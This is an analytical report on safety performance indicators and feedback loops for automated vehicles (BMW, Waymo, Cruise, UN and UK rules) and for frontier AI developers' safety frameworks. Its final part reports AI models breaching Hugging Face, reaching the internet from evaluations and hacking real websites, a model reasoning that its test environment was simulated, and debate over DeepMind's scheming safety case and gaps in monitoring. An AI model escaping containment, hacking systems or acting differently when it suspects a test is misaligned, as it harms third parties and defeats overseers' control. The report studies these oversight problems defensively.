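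Suppose the truck company releases its retrained snow detector in March and records no further violations until December. The meta-SPI for ineffective responses is not violated, but the trucks have encountered little heavy snow. The company would need about 300 heavy snowfalls without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1% of heavy snowfalls. It should judge the fix by the number of snowfalls and keep the restriction until the trucks have driven in enough of them, which they can do on a test track or with a safety driver on board.

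### What Ratiu and colleagues did not test

Ratiu and colleagues describe their work as an initial step. They did not apply the argument or the meta-SPIs to a real fleet, so there are no data on how often the meta-SPIs would raise alarms, how many would be false, or whether they would come early enough for a company to prevent a loss. They planned to ask the people involved for feedback, extend the argument and validate the meta-SPIs.

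The meta-SPIs also lack the precision that UL 4600 requires of ordinary SPIs. One detects cases in which a response does not "sufficiently" prevent further violations, but its definition doesn't specify how many further violations are too many, or the distance over which to count them. An SPI high in the safety case can also raise a false alarm by chance. There will usually be no violation below it, so the false alarm will look like a gap in coverage.

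Ratiu and colleagues chose not to challenge the claim that violations are collected dependably, because they considered it less uncertain than the others. This seems too optimistic. Severe crashes can destroy recorders, and a truck may lose its data connection in the same storm that its detector missed. Missing data can then look the same as good performance, and none of the eight meta-SPIs would show the difference. The company could compare the number of uploads with the number of trips. Herd and Heinemann suggest another safeguard, which is to increase uncertainty about a claim over time unless new evidence arrives. Confidence in the claim would then gradually fall if a truck stopped sending data.

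Even with perfect data collection, a violation does not show how much the risk has changed, as Denney and Pai object. *CUBICS* finds that runtime monitors typically report only whether a vehicle has broken a constraint, with no measure of confidence in the probability of failure. They also usually lack a way to carry this evidence through a modular argument. The company can see that the snow claim is false, but it has to work out separately how this affects the claim that the truck is safe when it leaves its ODD.

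### Loosening the threshold instead of fixing the system

The company can remove the violation without making the trucks any safer. It can raise the permitted miss rate from 1% to 4%, so that a fleet that misses 3% of heavy snowfalls is no longer in violation. This takes an afternoon, whereas a new snow detector takes a month. The company could also reword the claim so that the truck only has to detect heavy snow "in daylight", and leave the rest of the argument as it was.

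The meta-SPI for ineffective responses would not catch this mistake, because it detects further violations after the response, and a looser threshold makes those less likely. The meta-SPI for violations high in the safety case could eventually reveal it, but only after the company had been driving in snow for some time. The detector would still be causing near misses or crashes, even though its own SPI showed no violation.

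Some threshold changes are justified, so a company can't forbid them all. In the earlier example of a car with three sensors, each sensor's threshold was a 1% miss rate, and the higher claim allowed the three together to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the company raises the threshold to 1.5%, the formula gives about 1 missed pedestrian in 1,500, so the higher claim still holds. But the share of the allowance kept in reserve for pedestrians who are hard for several sensors to detect falls from 70% to 33%. Raising the threshold again to 1.8% leaves only about 4%. Each change passes the same calculation, but together they remove almost all the reserve for these hard-to-detect pedestrians, which the calculation doesn't account for.

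Denney and Pai show how two such changes can add up. In their runway example, the operator wants aircraft to exit the runway sooner, so it lets the camera-based steering stay engaged further from the intended path. The 49% rise in estimated risk follows this change, but the risk stays in the same broad category, which suggests that the change may be acceptable. The operator then also delays emergency braking. The estimated risk is now about 15 times the approved baseline and exceeds the target, even if no aircraft has yet run off the runway.

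As a simple safeguard, Denney and Pai leave the metric unchanged when the operator relaxes a protection. The metric still counts every failure to meet the original requirement, including those that the new rule permits. They also track the ratio of current risk to the approved baseline over time. A company that compared each change only with the previous one would see a series of small increases, while the ratio shows their combined effect, provided the risk model is right.

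A company can also decide on its responses before a violation occurs, when nobody is trying to protect a launch date or a month of repair work. For the trucks, it could write down that if the miss rate exceeds 2%, it will restrict driving in snow until the engineers have found the cause. Vague commitments postpone this decision. For example, one AI developer says it may update its safety cases if monitoring makes this necessary, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for more detail.

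The company should also record what it decided and why. Herd and Heinemann expect regulators and auditors to prefer periodic summaries and audit trails to live data, so that they can review how the company handled violations and justified its decisions. The record could include the share of violations that the company resolved only by changing a threshold or rewording a claim. This share would be a useful meta-SPI, because a rise would suggest that the company was adapting the safety case to the vehicle's faults.

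Someone outside the team responsible for the repair should approve threshold changes, since that team benefits most from a looser threshold. UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the company, which makes the record more important. An assessor who sees only the current safety case for the car with three sensors will find a threshold of 1.8%, a calculation that supports it, and a fleet that meets it.

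## Field feedback in practice: vehicle fleets and their regulators

Outside reviewers can judge how a company handled a violation only if somebody noticed and recorded it. BMW relies on its own staff to watch its fleet. A video and cameras on school buses revealed that Waymo vehicles had failed to stop for the buses. Cruise had evidence of a serious failure and did not pass all of it on. Regulators have responded with rules on monitoring after release, but most of these rules are about reporting, with much less about what happens to the safety case.

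### BMW's Level 3 system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks at something else. At Level 3 automation, the driver has to take over when the system signals. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the system. Werling works at BMW, and his co-authors work at two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich.

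They give several reasons for watching the cars after release. Engineers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, or conditions on the road may differ from what they assumed. The mix of scenarios may also shift over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their example, the risk assessment shows that frequent minimal risk manoeuvres matter for safety, so a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, predefined criteria determine when BMW must immediately shut the system down there.

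Restricting operation in this way does BMW little harm, because the driver is already in the car and can drive instead, whereas a robotaxi company that closes an area loses all its trips there. BMW still needs a criterion that separates a real problem from chance. Suppose the system operates on 500 stretches of motorway, with an average of 0.1 manoeuvres a month on each. Chance alone would produce two or more manoeuvres on about two stretches every month, but three or more on only one stretch about every 13 months. A limit of three a month would therefore seldom close a road because of chance alone. But it would miss a badly marked junction where only two cars had stopped, so the team would still have to read the individual cases.

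The review covers only manoeuvres that the cars carried out, so it omits any car that should have stopped but drove on. BMW would have to learn about such a failure from a crash, a complaint or some other indicator.

Werling and colleagues conclude that the system is operating "within the expected norms". This is BMW's own assessment, and they give no manoeuvre count, distance driven or threshold to support it. They present the round-the-clock review as an example, and they say that the paper's examples sacrifice some realism for clarity. The paper is therefore better evidence of how BMW designed its monitoring than of what the monitoring found.

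In another of their examples, which uses illustrative numbers, data from customers' cars lead engineers to change a design. In a simulated scenario, something intrudes into the car's lane. The simulation gives about 1.1 injuries per million hours at or above the middle of three severity levels, roughly ten times the risk budget for all scenarios combined. The car's speed accounts for most of the risk, but a lower top speed would make the system much less useful. Fleet data then show that the intrusions come from congested traffic in the next lane. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in that lane, which brings the estimated risk within the budget.

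### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car pulling around the front of such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle that hid the lights and stop arm.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Its investigators noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were driving about two million more each week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

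The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded many of them. Cameras on its buses film vehicles that pass illegally, and by 20 November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district said five of the violations happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo kept operating.

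In December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. A recall for a software fault can be an over-the-air update, and Waymo reported that all the affected cars had the new version by 17 November. The district recorded further violations after that date, including some in January 2026. That month the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own investigation.

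The board's preliminary report described a violation on 12 January to which both the software and a remote assistant contributed. The car stopped for the bus and prompted the assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A preliminary report sets out facts without determining a cause, so this one does not establish how many of the other violations happened the same way. But it does show that better detection of stop arms could not have fully fixed the problem.

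None of these violations injured a child. Waymo said at the time that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and an SPI based on such crashes would have shown no violation. Waymo needed an SPI that measured the share of stopped school buses with active signals that its cars passed illegally. It would test the claim that the cars obey the law around school buses and serve as a leading indicator of collisions with children.

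To see how early this SPI could have given a warning, suppose the safety case allowed one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses, and that Waymo's cars in Austin encountered 50 stopped buses on each of 60 school days. The number of encounters is invented. A fleet exactly at the allowed rate would average three violations in those 3,000 encounters and have about a 1% chance of eight or more. If the 19 real violations were evenly spread, the eighth would have come after about 25 school days, seven weeks before the district's count on 20 November.

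The car's own real-time log would not be enough, because a car that fails to detect the stop arm, or acts on a wrong answer from a remote assistant, logs a lawful pass. Waymo would need a second source, such as the district's cameras or staff who review the recordings of every encounter with a school bus. The recordings often show more than the car had detected when it started to move, because the car films the bus from new angles as it drives past. An SPI that counted violations this way would cover errors by both the software and the assistants. UL 4600 does not cover whether remote staff can do their job safely, so an SPI on the behaviour of the whole vehicle is especially useful.

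Waymo could have used the same SPI to test the November update. At 50 encounters a day, it would have needed another 60 school days without a violation to support the claim at 95% confidence. It could not have known by early December that the update was good enough, but a few new violations showed that the problem remained. The meta-SPI for ineffective responses is meant to detect this pattern.

### Driverless cars and first responders

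In July 2026, NHTSA wrote a letter about driverless vehicles obstructing first responders and called the pattern a "functional insufficiency". The term comes from ISO 21448. As Werling and colleagues explain, it refers to hazardous behaviour that arises from a vehicle's perception or decision-making, and the standard distinguishes it from a fault. For example, a car may stop in front of a fire station while all its sensors and computers are working as designed.

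An insufficiency is a missing ability rather than a broken part, so the company has to add the ability, for example by teaching the car to recognise a fire hose or a police officer's hand signals, or else keep its cars away from emergency scenes. It also has to change its safety case if the case treats stopping as a safe response whenever the car is confused, because that argument covers the people in and around the car but not someone waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking.

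Koopman and Widen reported that San Francisco's fire department had been counting such incidents for years. A useful SPI would measure how long a car takes to clear the way after a responder first needs it to move, and set a limit on the share of encounters that take longer than, say, one minute. As with the school buses, people outside the company hold some of the best data. Clause 16.3.3 of UL 4600, on using other data to improve SPIs, gives a company a reason to ask for it.

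### Cruise and the withheld information

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning but left it out of its first reports to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the video up to the initial stop. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they behaved after a collision, and in 2024 it paid penalties for incomplete and false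 reporting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

No extra SPI would have prevented this, because Cruise already had the evidence. The manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian further was meant to reduce risk, so a review of every minimal risk manoeuvre, as in BMW's example, would have brought it to engineers' attention immediately. The failure came afterwards, in reporting to the regulator. A regulator that read only about a collision caused by another driver had no reason to question the claim that pulling over after a collision is safe.

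### UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It is binding in countries that apply it, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has largely the same technical content but is a template for a second group of countries, which includes the United States, China and Canada. Each of these countries decides whether and how to put it into national law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

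Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in its notice dated 30 July 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast that the new rules would enter into force sooner, in roughly one month. Until the Regulation takes effect, manufacturers in the EU can seek approval for fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

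Both texts apply to systems at Level 3 and above, and rest on the same parts:

- **Safety case.** The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must manage safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, and undergo regular audits.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer must watch its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them.
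- **Data storage.** Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data in a form that authorities can retrieve.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The system has to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the texts give no numerical threshold for this, so the manufacturer has to find one and defend it, as with UL 4600. The main difference from UL 4600 is that someone outside the company then reviews the safety case. Under Regulation No. 185 the reviewer is the authority that approves the vehicle, and under the global text it may be a designated assessor.

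Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the draft global text links the safety case to field data. Manufacturers need processes for monitoring and investigating occurrences, and must use what they learn to refine the hazards they have identified. The safety case should therefore address any new hazard that an occurrence reveals. This process resembles the loop in UL 4600, although it can start without the violation of a numerical threshold.

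The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car makers in the US market, supported adopting the draft but argued in its comments that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. It also asked that the required independent reviewer be allowed to work for the manufacturer. If countries accept that request and the alliance is right about capacity, there could be little outside review, because the authority would rely on a manufacturer's employee to review a safety case that it cannot fully assess itself.

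### Which occurrences companies must report

Manufacturers send the authorities responsible for the vehicles short-term reports on individual events they should hear about soon, and periodic reports on the fleet over time. The texts distinguish "critical" from "significant" occurrences, and annexes list which events belong in each type of report.

Injuries and physical damage are among the criteria. The alliance objects that the injury criterion, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objects to counting every crash after which a vehicle has to be towed, because a light knock can disable a sensor and leave an automated car unable to drive. These objections are reasonable if the criteria are used to measure severity. A sensor broken by a light knock may still be worth knowing about, but such failures should be counted separately so that they don't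 distort the count of serious crashes.

Companies must also report failures to meet the driving requirements, with or without a crash. An early draft of the guidance listed "collision" as an example of such a failure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal to delete this example, on the grounds that other road users cause some collisions and some are unavoidable. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would include systematic or repeated deviations from the driving requirements, and departures from the safety case's description of remote assistance. Some failures would reveal such a serious risk that a single report would be enough.

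Under that reading, Waymo's school-bus violations would be reportable. The driving requirements include compliance with traffic rules, and 19 violations in one city are clearly repeated. The remote assistant's mistake might also count, if the safety case included a claim that assistants would identify buses correctly. The third proposed category is particularly close to an SPI because it compares what happens on the road with the claims in the safety case.

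In November 2026, GRVA, the UN working party that oversees the drafting group, submitted a guidance document to the World Forum. The guidance helps manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently but creates no new obligations. In October, the UK sent the drafting group a list of flaws in the rules themselves. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, they include a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", missing rows in the reporting templates, undefined units, and no provision for recording when someone switches the driving system off remotely. Companies that interpret the definition differently will report different events, and authorities could mistake a difference in reporting for a difference in safety.

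### What the Commission wants to add

The European Commission presented candidate amendments to the UN rules in October 2026. Two of them would bring the rules much closer to UL 4600.

The first would add leading SPIs. Reporting now centres on occurrences, many of which involve harm or a clear failure. With leading SPIs, an authority could see a fleet's driving deteriorate before the crash count rose. The Commission cites the SHRP2 study of human drivers as supporting evidence.

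The second would create explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. If a manufacturer reports that its vehicles repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, an authority may already ask questions, and the manufacturer's own safety management system should lead it to act. An explicit loop would require the manufacturer to connect the finding to a correction, and someone to review whether the approval still holds. Because the approval is based on the safety case, that review would be hard to do without checking which claim had failed.

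Such an amendment is needed because only the rules, not the guidance, can make the feedback loop mandatory. In April, the Commission proposed new wording for the guidance's explanation of reportable occurrences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the wording links monitoring and reporting to analysis, system updates and continuous improvement, but removes the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation.

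Several other candidates relate to the failures described above. An emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures would apply to events like the San Francisco power cut. A clearer split between the duties of operators and manufacturers would help settle who is responsible for a remote assistant's mistake. The Commission also wants objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for the sudden change of speed in a crash, which would measure severity better than whether a vehicle was towed.

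All of this is still at the proposal stage. The working group's plan for the second phase runs from 2026 to 2028, and its first meeting is due in The Hague in December 2026. One item on the group's list is Japan's request to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan's paper lists reproducibility and root-cause analysis among the concerns. Such systems could make feedback loops harder to close, because even if an authority requires a manufacturer to investigate every violation, engineers may be unable to find out why the model drove past a bus.

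### The United States and the United Kingdom

US federal law relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards. Under its crash-reporting order, companies must report crashes in which the automated system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. The current deadlines, set out in a Federal Register notice, are five days for the most severe crashes and monthly for less severe ones that meet a minimum level of property damage. A company that identifies a safety defect must also notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. Neither duty requires a safety case. The US has to consider the global technical regulation, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) confirms that a country may decline to adopt it if it explains why, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy it into law. NHTSA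 is instead revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and emergency responders. Its consultation opened on 31 July 2026 and will run for a year. California goes further on reporting, because a failure can be reportable there without a crash. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* asks companies to list failures of the driving system by cause, such as software, weather, construction or loss of communication.

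The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for "in-use regulation". Each authorised vehicle has a company that is legally responsible for how it drives, and the vehicle must keep meeting the standard that justified its authorisation. The government must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish a report every year, so it does not depend entirely on what each company chooses to measure. TRL's report on leading measures was part of the preparation for this monitoring. The government can also demand information, issue compliance notices and fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act directly addresses the failure in the Cruise case by making it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning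 blame. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### Reporting a failure and revising the argument

The rules differ most in what they require after a company has reported a failure.

| Rule | Reports to an authority | Revision of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | None required | Companies must act on SPI violations and keep the safety case valid |
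| US federal law | Crashes and safety defects | No safety case required |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation | Critical and significant occurrences, and failures to meet driving requirements | Companies must use findings to refine hazards; a direct link to approval review is only a proposal |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Information that the regulations or the authority require | No explicit duty in the Act, but the authority can change or withdraw an authorisation |

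A company that follows only UL 4600 can find a false claim in its safety argument and correct both the argument and the vehicle without telling anyone. US law requires companies to report crashes and defects to NHTSA, but it lets them release a software update without working out which part of their reasoning was wrong.

The school-bus case shows why the second omission matters. A recall describes a defect and a remedy, and Waymo's described software that could let a car pass a stopped bus. To revise a safety case, engineers would have had to list everything that the claim about school buses relied on, including the remote assistants' answers. They might then have looked for errors by assistants before 12 January. Federal law did not require anyone to look for these errors, and engineers who did might still have missed them.

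Regulation No. 185 could close much of this gap in the countries that apply it, because the authority that receives a manufacturer's reports has also reviewed its safety case. Whether it does will depend on how authorities use the reports. If they file them and wait for the next audit, a manufacturer could report the same failure for months while keeping an approval based on a claim that those reports had disproved.

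## What developers of general-purpose AI monitor after release

The leading developers of general-purpose AI publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and they monitor the models after release. This gives them many parts of the UL 4600 loop. But they rarely tie a particular claim in their arguments to a number measured in use and a threshold set in advance for that number.

### Published safety arguments

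Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In each report, Anthropic covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's August 2026 report comes close to a safety case on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions. As the blogger thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it rests on numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to hide what they are thinking or doing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Another is that catastrophic harm would probably be prevented, partly because a model would have to think so much to plan it that monitoring would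 catch the planning at least once. The share of known misbehaviour that the monitors miss would be a natural SPI for that claim.

OpenAI documents a justification for accepting the risks of each model covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework*, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Engineers who write an SPI do much the same, but must express the condition as a number. The framework gives no numerical examples.

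Google DeepMind researchers have published a full safety case. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

Most published thresholds concern a model's capabilities, which developers measure mainly in tests before release. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

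Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that remains in use, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI can also treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has reached it, even if the model has not demonstrated the capability.

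Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. According to thezvi, an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

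Crossing that threshold no longer leads to an automatic pause. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace of development. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

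DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels that concern it. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below those levels. That assumption fails if capabilities jump between tests.

A capability threshold can work like the threshold in an SPI. If the safety case claims that a model cannot do something and a test shows that it can, the claim is false. But this stops working when the tests are so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks, because they can't show that the latest model is more dangerous. In the August Risk Report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

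The thresholds and test schedules also change. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat. The new threshold covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and thezvi worries that this leaves out other routes to such a weapon.

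Both reasons are plausible, but these changes carry the same danger as raising an SPI's limit after a violation. Anthropic does at least publish each one, so outsiders can see how the policy has changed.

### What companies measure in use

Anthropic's log includes a 2024 plan for monitoring released models. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, screen questions and answers as they are written. Afterwards, a small model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. If staff find a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards, they patch it and retrain the classifiers.

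OpenAI learns of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. It expanded its monitoring in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the monitoring now covers most internal and external uses, including every internal use in which a model has tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% additional computing power.

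The companies publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth the attackers gained from AI. Such cases can reveal a kind of attack nobody had planned for. But they don't include a measure of exposure, such as the number of conversations screened, so a reader cannot tell whether misuse is becoming more common or Anthropic is getting better at finding it.

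Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a numerical limit on anything the company measures in public use. The gap is clearest for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand, yet this is the only risk category in its framework without defined tiers.

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, which left about 400,000 conversations a day unscreened. A simple limit on the number of unscreened conversations could have exposed this serious failure.

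If Anthropic had claimed in a safety case that classifiers screen all such traffic, it could have defined an SPI as the number of conversations minus the number screened, with a limit of zero. That SPI would have exceeded its limit on the first day. Counting the classifiers' alarms would not have revealed the gap, because unscreened conversations raise no alarms. Anthropic eventually found the gap and disclosed it in its August Risk Report, but none of its own rules had specified how large a gap was too large.

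### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model under evaluation had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. In a safety case, the incident would have disproved a claim that such isolation was sufficient.

OpenAI's response covered several parts of the loop. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection for research, internal use and public use. That month, four outside organisations began evaluating OpenAI's model alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, as *Our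 first phase of embedded assessments* explains.

One of the new measures closely resembles an SPI with an agreed response. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The limit is zero connections, and OpenAI chose the response before any violation. OpenAI can also stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures protect the training environment, though, and OpenAI has not published an equivalent limit for public use.

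Anthropic found similar failures only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days later and found an April incident that had gone unnoticed for about three months. In one incident, Mythos 5 identified that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the environment was simulated.

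According to thezvi, models in these evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. If each hack took place in a single run, a reviewer who read a random 1% of those runs would have had only a 3% chance of seeing any of them. But every run violated the assumption that the test environment had no internet access. An automatic check of whether the environment could reach an outside address would have detected the problem the first time. Leveson's type of leading indicator, which monitors an assumption, would have worked much better here than a search for bad behaviour.

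Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Because the incidents happened in other organisations' test environments, the company also asked every outside tester that works with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

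Anthropic also revised its argument in response to evidence from operation. In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had increased its uncertainty. But thezvi points out that the numbered claims in the August report still lead to "very low", and that Anthropic adds the extra caution at the end. UL 4600 would also require the engineers to find out which claim was wrong. A likely candidate is the claim that monitoring would catch a model at least once, since these models went uncaught for months.

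### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), an examination of DeepMind's argument about scheming. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, and had only limited contact with DeepMind.

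DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means that the model understands its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. DeepMind then cites tests to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Barrett and colleagues dispute the first step by citing cases in which ordinary mistakes caused enormous damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system whose controls failed was enough to cause the damage, without any stealth. On the second step, the reviewers find moderate evidence that the model did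 poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in real use.

Even if this argument were sound, it would stop holding as DeepMind's models improved. The company is trying to make them more capable, and some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case, such as situational awareness and planning, also make a model more useful. A car maker seldom has this problem, because a better camera makes a claim about detecting pedestrians easier to support.

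Barrett and colleagues want developers to state how long a safety case is meant to hold and to specify in advance the re-evaluation triggers that would require them to reassess it, such as a model update, a jump in capabilities or a wider deployment. They also ask for monitoring that can detect when the case has been undermined, and for measurable limits tied to the model version, the deployment and the capability thresholds. An SPI violation would be one such trigger, but a model update would require a reassessment even if every SPI was within its limit.

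OpenAI and Anthropic already have some triggers for updating their risk analyses. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic analyses the risks of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI updates its report on a model sold in the EU when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It gives further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples.

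With words such as "significantly" and "materially", the companies must judge each situation as it arises, when they may want to release a product. A measurable limit would settle part of the question earlier. The reviewers' standards may be harsh for DeepMind's case, since it is unclear whether the company used it to decide on a release or published it purely as research. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field.

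### Key risk and control indicators

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, compares company policies with the practices of other high-risk industries. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gives a reason and a suggestion for improvement with each score.

Two kinds of indicator are central to their approach:

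- A **key risk indicator** (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge.
- A **key control indicator** (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks.

The developer pairs each key risk indicator (KRI) threshold with a threshold for its safeguards. For example, a model might pass the KRI threshold if it helps novices solve more than half of a set of laboratory problems. The developer must then show that its classifiers block at least 99% of attempts to misuse this ability. If they block fewer, the developer should pause development or deployment until they reach 99%.

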